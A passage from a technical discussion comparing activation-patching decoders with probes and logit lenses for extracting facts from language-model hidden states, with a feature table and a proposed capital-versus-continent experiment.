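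Matching the decoder to the target model matters most for facts. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares decoders built from the target model itself with one built from Qwen3-4B. The target's own decoder almost always did better on fact retrieval, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The paper attributes this to small errors in translating states between models, which can lose specific details. But both models are larger than Qwen3-4B and probably store more facts, which could also explain the gap.

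The table summarises how each feature affects the comparison.

| Feature of the task | Favours a patching decoder | Favours a probe or lens | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | Many, or unknown in advance | Few and known (probe) | A probe can output only labels from its training data |
| Examples per label | None or a few | Hundreds or more (probe) | A probe has to fit its weights, while an untrained decoder doesn't |
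| Length of the answer | Several tokens | One token (lens) or yes/no (probe) | A lens ranks single tokens, and generating text can lose information |
| Whether the decoder already knows the fact | Yes, but the score then says little about the state | No (probe, if it has enough labels) | The decoder's layers can supply a fact once they recognise the subject |
| Source layer | Early to middle for attributes, middle for the next token | Late for attributes (probe), last for the next token (lens ties) | Late states shift towards the output, and a late patch leaves few layers to process them |
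| Whether the answer is in the text | Yes, if the state preserves that part of the text, but reading the text works as well | No, if the state represents the answer and labels exist (probe) | A decoder can reconstruct or paraphrase the text |

These features often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. In "Extracting an entity's attributes: patching against logistic regression", relations with many labels also had few examples per label, and the facts were limited to those the decoder could answer correctly.

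An experiment could separate these explanations by decoding both the capital and the continent of 190 countries from the same hidden states. "Capital" has 190 labels with one example each, while "continent" has about six labels with an average of about 30 examples. The decoder probably stores both facts for most countries. If its lead over the probe disappeared on continents at every source layer, the shortage of examples per label would explain most of the lead. If the lead remained in early layers, the decoder's extra computation or its stored facts would be the more likely cause.
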